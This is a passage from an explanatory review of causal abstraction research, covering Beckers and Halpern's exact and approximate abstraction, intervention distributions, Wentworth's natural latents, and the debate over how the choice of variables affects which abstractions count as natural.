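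No low-level variable can affect two high-level ones, so the groups are separate and the abstraction is constructive.

This condition probably does not count as minor. The proof uses only τ and not the equations of either model, so the condition establishes something that, under the conjecture, was supposed to follow from causal agreement. The condition also rules out the hospital example, even though listing results by patient is a sensible way to summarise the machines' output.

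### What the published literature says

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) claim to have found strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Their examples concern concepts that a neural network stores as directions across several neurons. In the first example, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions that don't line up with the two low-level variables. In another, three concepts share a two-dimensional space.

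Neither seems to be strong by Beckers and Halpern's definition. In the first example, let the low-level variables be A and B and the concepts be A + B and A − B. Setting only A lets each concept take any value but forces them to add up to 2A, so this intervention has no translation. Setting both variables sets both concepts, and no intervention sets just one, so the translations don't include every high-level intervention. In the second example, any two of the concepts determine the third, so τ isn't surjective. Englberger and Dhami's claim depends on their framework allowing interventions directly on concepts, which Beckers and Halpern's doesn't allow.

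*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes constructive abstraction as the most common type and the only one that can satisfy the "realistic conditions" it places on causal models. This restricts which models to consider but doesn't prove the conjecture for strong abstractions in general. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture, a counterexample that meets Beckers and Halpern's definition, or a restatement that specifies the missing conditions.

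## Approximate abstraction and the path to natural abstractions

*Definitions of Causal Abstraction* deals only with exact agreement, so a high-level model that is slightly wrong about one intervention fails just as a useless model does. But most scientific models are slightly wrong. For example, real gases follow the ideal gas law only roughly. The researcher who asked Wentworth for his counterexample also pointed him to a follow-up paper on this problem, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), which measures how far a high-level model is from being an exact τ-abstraction.

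### Measuring the error

They start with a distance d between high-level states. For each context u and allowed intervention i, the two routes to a high-level prediction end at two states, and d gives the gap between them. The distance between the models is

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of [max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)))]

The maximum corresponds to the worst combination of context and intervention, and the minimum to the most favourable way of matching low-level contexts with high-level ones. If the result is at most α, the high-level model is a τ-α-approximate abstraction, which is an ordinary τ-abstraction when α is 0.

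We can work out the error by hand for the average that failed earlier. The low-level equations are Y1 = X1 and Y2 = X1 + X2. Suppose each X lies between 0 and 4, and the high-level model predicts mean(Y) = 1.5·mean(X). Setting X to (4, 0) makes mean(Y) equal 4, and setting it to (0, 4) makes mean(Y) equal 2. Both interventions translate to mean(X) ← 2, so the high-level model predicts 3 for both. It is off by 1 each time, and no other case has a larger error, so α = 1. No other high-level model in these two variables can do better, because it must also make the same prediction for both interventions, and any number is at least 1 away from either 2 or 4.

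The size of α depends on the choice of d, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. One researcher may care about errors in people's height and another about errors in their gender, and each can give the other variable a weight of zero. Strictly, a zero weight violates the requirement that any two different states be a nonzero distance apart, and it means α can be 0 even though the models disagree.

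Their main example is El Niño. The low-level model contains the wind speed and sea surface temperature at each point of a grid over the equatorial Pacific, and the winds affect the temperatures. The high-level model has one variable C for the wind pattern and one variable E for the temperature pattern, each with only a few values. An earlier team had learned such a model from data, requiring that setting C to a given value have the same effect on E whichever individual winds produced that value. One of the values of E matched what climate scientists call El Niño. The high-level model fit the low-level one only approximately, and the error is the largest distance between the value of E that summarises the detailed sea temperatures and the value predicted from C.

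When the contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the error over contexts instead of using the worst context, but they still use the worst intervention. They state that α = 0 again means exact abstraction, which they define for these models as having the same distribution after every intervention. The earlier drug example contradicts this. Its two models have the same distribution after every intervention, but each patient's outcome depends on the drug in only one of the models. The models therefore disagree about each patient either with the drug or without it. For at least one of these two interventions, they disagree about at least half the patients, so α can't be 0.

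### Interventions that nobody would make

Judging an abstraction by its worst-case intervention is too strict for a variable like temperature. One could in principle set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model that uses only the average would then make bad predictions. A real heater with a fan, however, warms the room fairly evenly.

Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention j, it gives the probability Pr(i | j) that someone carries out j by making the low-level intervention i. The error for j is then an average over contexts and over the ways of carrying out j:

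error(j) = Σ_u Pr(u) · Σ_i Pr(i | j) · d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), j))

The distance between the models is the largest error over all j, again with the best matching of contexts. The commenter on Wentworth's review thought this was the paper's most useful idea. A model of temperature doesn't need to stay accurate when someone freezes half the room and burns the other half to get the right average.

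In the averaging example, suppose that people who set mean(X) to 2 choose (2, 2) 90 percent of the time, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) 5 percent of the time each. The prediction is exactly right for (2, 2), so the error for this intervention falls from 1 to 0.1. The strange cases can't be given zero probability, because the definition requires every i that translates to j to have a positive probability.

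The formula averages the sizes of the errors, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The caption of the paper's diagram instead describes the distance between the two average outcomes. By that measure, the averaging model would look perfect for a heater that produced only (4, 0) and (0, 4), equally often.

The intervention distribution describes the people and machines that make the interventions, and neither causal model contains it. The same high-level model can therefore be accurate for a room with a fan heater and poor for a room heated with a blowtorch.

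### Splitting an approximate abstraction in two

Scientists often reach an approximate model in two steps. For the ideal gas law, they first approximate by assuming that the particles collide without friction, then abstract by replacing the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature. Beckers and colleagues ask when an approximate abstraction can be split this way, into a change to the low-level model's equations and an exact abstraction of the changed model.

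In the averaging model, changing Y2 = X1 + X2 to Y2 = 0.5·X1 + 1.5·X2 makes mean(Y) exactly 1.5·mean(X). The change moves Y2 by at most 2 and therefore moves mean(Y) by at most 1, which matches the earlier error.

They prove that such an intermediate model always exists if τ uses separate groups of variables, as in a constructive abstraction, but it may not exist otherwise. In their counterexample, A, B and C are binary and all equal 0 unless someone intervenes. The high-level variable D is 1 if A and B differ, and E is 1 if B and C differ. Setting A alone or B alone still leaves every combination of D and E possible, so both interventions translate to the empty one, and the high-level model always gives D = E = 0. To make the abstraction exact, A would have to copy B whenever someone sets B, and B would have to copy A whenever someone sets A, but the models don't allow such a feedback loop.

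The theorem is weaker than it seems, because the intermediate model could be a poor approximation of the original. The two models must have the same variables and allowed interventions, but the theorem doesn't limit how much their predictions can differ.

The opposite order, exact abstraction followed by approximation at the high level, can fail even with separate groups. If X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and the groups are {X1, X3} and {X2}, then each group affects the other, so an exact high-level model would again need a loop.

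### What matters far away

Wentworth takes a different approach in *Public Static* (June 2020), a more polished statement of ideas from his sequence. He starts from a very general definition, in which a high-level model discards information but can still be used to answer some set of questions about the low-level one. This definition is too easy to satisfy, because any map counts as a correct map of any territory if one chooses only questions that the map can be used to answer.

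Wentworth's solution is to require correct answers about things far away. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages on the chip affect what appears on the screen only through the numbers they represent. Noise in the components in between wipes out other information about the voltages. An earlier post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, gives the example of a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. All that matters from the San Francisco route when planning the Los Angeles route is the choice of highway and the arrival time.

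In symbols, let X be the part of the system to summarise, Z the noisy variables near it, and Y anything further away. A summary f(X) is good enough if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

For a whole system, each low-level part X^L_i gets a summary X^H_i = f_i(X^L_i). For any set S of parts that are far from one another,

P[X^L_S, X^H_S] = P[X^H_S] · ∏_{i∈S} P[X^L_i | X^H_i]

This means that distant parts are independent once one knows their summaries. Any connection between them goes through the summaries.

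Wentworth then adds interventions. If T is a set of parts far from S, the strict version requires that, for any low-level values x*,

P[X^L_S, X^H_S | do(X^L_T = x*)] = P[X^H_S | do(X^H_T = f_T(x*))] · ∏_{i∈S} P[X^L_i | X^H_i]

He considers this too strong for many physical systems. A fluid model shouldn't have to stay correct when someone pushes all the molecules in a cell into one corner. The weaker version therefore replaces the intervention on the left with

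do(X^L_T = sample(x* | f_T(x*)))

One draws the low-level state at random from the states with the right summary, instead of choosing it exactly. Wentworth adds that the draw could follow some other distribution, for instance one that reflects the machine carrying out the intervention.

This is close to the intervention distribution, but compares probability distributions instead of averaging errors. Suppose setting mean(X) to 2 produces (4, 0) and (0, 4) equally often. A high-level model that predicts a mean(Y) of 4 or 2 with equal probability has the right distribution. Beckers and colleagues' measure would still give it an average error of 1, because its prediction doesn't depend on which of the two pairs occurred.

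Exact abstraction is the special case with no noisy variables between the abstracted part and the rest of the system. For example, the rest of a program depends on a function only through the function's inputs and outputs, however close the rest of the program is. Such systems are usually deterministic, so the main test is whether predictions about interventions are correct. In this case Wentworth's approach is closest to Beckers and Halpern's.

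*Public Static* doesn't solve the problem Wentworth raised in his review. It computes each summary from its own fixed, separate part of the low-level model, which is the restriction he criticised in constructive abstraction. It also has no equivalent of α. Wentworth notes that predictions from most abstractions aren't perfectly accurate, but his equations require the probabilities themselves to match exactly. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* asked about leaks such as row hammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows. The equations can rule out a summary that has such a leak, but they can't measure how bad the leak is.

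### From testing a model to finding one

Beckers and Halpern take two models and a map τ as given and ask whether the second is an abstraction of the first. Wentworth wants to find a system's natural high-level variables without being given a high-level model.

A consistency test alone can't answer this. Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), a plan for defining abstractions of computer programs and neural networks, points out that one can pass trivially by keeping the whole computation as the "abstraction" or by mapping every state to a single state that carries no information. Jenner therefore also wants an abstraction to be as small as possible and to predict the things one cares about.

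Wentworth's later answer drops the single distant variable Y and treats the parts of the system symmetrically. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, and a latent variable Λ, one that a mind uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, each with an allowed error in bits:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are almost independent once one knows Λ, so D_KL(P[X1, X2, Λ] ‖ P[Λ]·P[X1 | Λ]·P[X2 | Λ]) ≤ ε_med.
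- Redundancy: each part on its own almost determines Λ, so H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε_red.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the true distribution is from one in which the independence is perfect. H(Λ | X1) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X1. For two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium, temperature roughly meets both conditions. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of the other.

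A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin flips that agree 90 percent of the time. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from each coin separately, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins agree. Using X1 as Λ gives perfect mediation but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, while using a constant gives perfect redundancy but a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

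The main theorem shows why the two conditions matter together. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and each of them almost determines another variable Λ′, then Λ almost determines Λ′ too:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2·ε_red

If one can learn something from either part alone, both parts contain that information, so the mediator must contain it too. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines this to within about 0.12 bits.

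Any two minds that make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and have natural latents for them, therefore have nearly the same latent. A mind with a natural latent Λ can also be sure of translating it into the terms of any other mind whose latent mediates between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents give this guarantee. X1 and X2 must each determine Λ, because the other mind might use either one as its latent.

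The redundancy condition fails in the gas example if temperature can take any real value, because a finite chunk of gas never determines the temperature exactly and H(Λ | X1) is infinite. One has to round the temperature first, much as the coin example reduces the bias to "mostly heads" or "mostly tails".

More importantly for causal abstraction, neither condition involves interventions. Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature. This could be because the weather affects both, or because the first sends its reading to the second. The probabilities can be the same in both cases, and then the temperature is a natural latent in both. But warming the first thermometer by hand changes the second reading only in the second case. A natural latent is therefore a candidate for a high-level variable, and one still needs a test like Beckers and Halpern's to check whether it supports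 correct predictions about interventions.

### Where the review had a documented influence

The review's page lists three later items on the forums that link to it. Jenner's agenda mentions the review as a summary of Beckers and Halpern in a list of research on causal models. Jenner writes that his framework is much closer to that research than to Wentworth's mathematics, partly because a fully known, deterministic computation has no noise to wipe out details. He also cites the original papers, so the review may have been only one of several ways he found them. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* recommends the review to readers who want a summary of Beckers and Halpern. The third is a comment from March 2024 on a critique of Wentworth's research.

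The link to Wentworth's own later work is less direct. He told a reader that he had drafted several posts defining abstraction through transformations of causal models, before deciding that its essential feature is discarding information. This suggests that causal abstraction was a stage in his thinking, but it doesn't show what he took from Beckers and Halpern. *Public Static* doesn't credit Beckers and colleagues with the idea of sampling interventions, although Wentworth talked with the commenter who described their version. *Natural Latents* cites neither the review nor any paper on causal abstraction.

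### Does the answer depend on how one divides the world?

The March 2024 comment discusses *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique by Jenner and two co-authors. One of the critique's objections is that Wentworth's definitions depend on the choice of variables. If so, particular high-level variables are favoured only after someone has divided a system into low-level ones.

In the gas example, whether temperature is a natural latent depends on how the variables are chosen. It is one if X1 and X2 are two distant chunks of the gas. If X1 instead contains the temperatures of both chunks and X2 contains all their remaining details, the two variables together carry the same information as before, but temperature can no longer be determined from X2 alone.

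Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others. For example, variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space make no sense. How one describes each patch internally doesn't affect the result. By this standard, the Eulerian description of a fluid, with a variable for each place, is a better starting point than the Lagrangian one, with a variable for each particle.

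Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He noted that physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable but isn't local. He also pointed out that many small, local changes of variables can add up to a change that mixes variables across the whole system.

*Natural Latents* doesn't settle the dispute, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two minds agree on some way to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. They have made more progress on another of the critique's objections, which Wentworth had accepted, that the theorems applied only in infinite limits. The theorems now include error terms, so they also apply to finite systems.

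Locality is a reasonable answer for gases and fluids, but it helps less with neural networks, where a concept may be spread across many neurons. The more recent post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that causal abstraction can't remove the subjective choice of variables, "only relocate it". It cites a 2025 result that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them is unrestricted. Researchers avoid this by allowing only certain maps, such as linear ones, but that restriction is also a choice. The post advises researchers to define each variable in plain language, have people check many examples by hand, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it.
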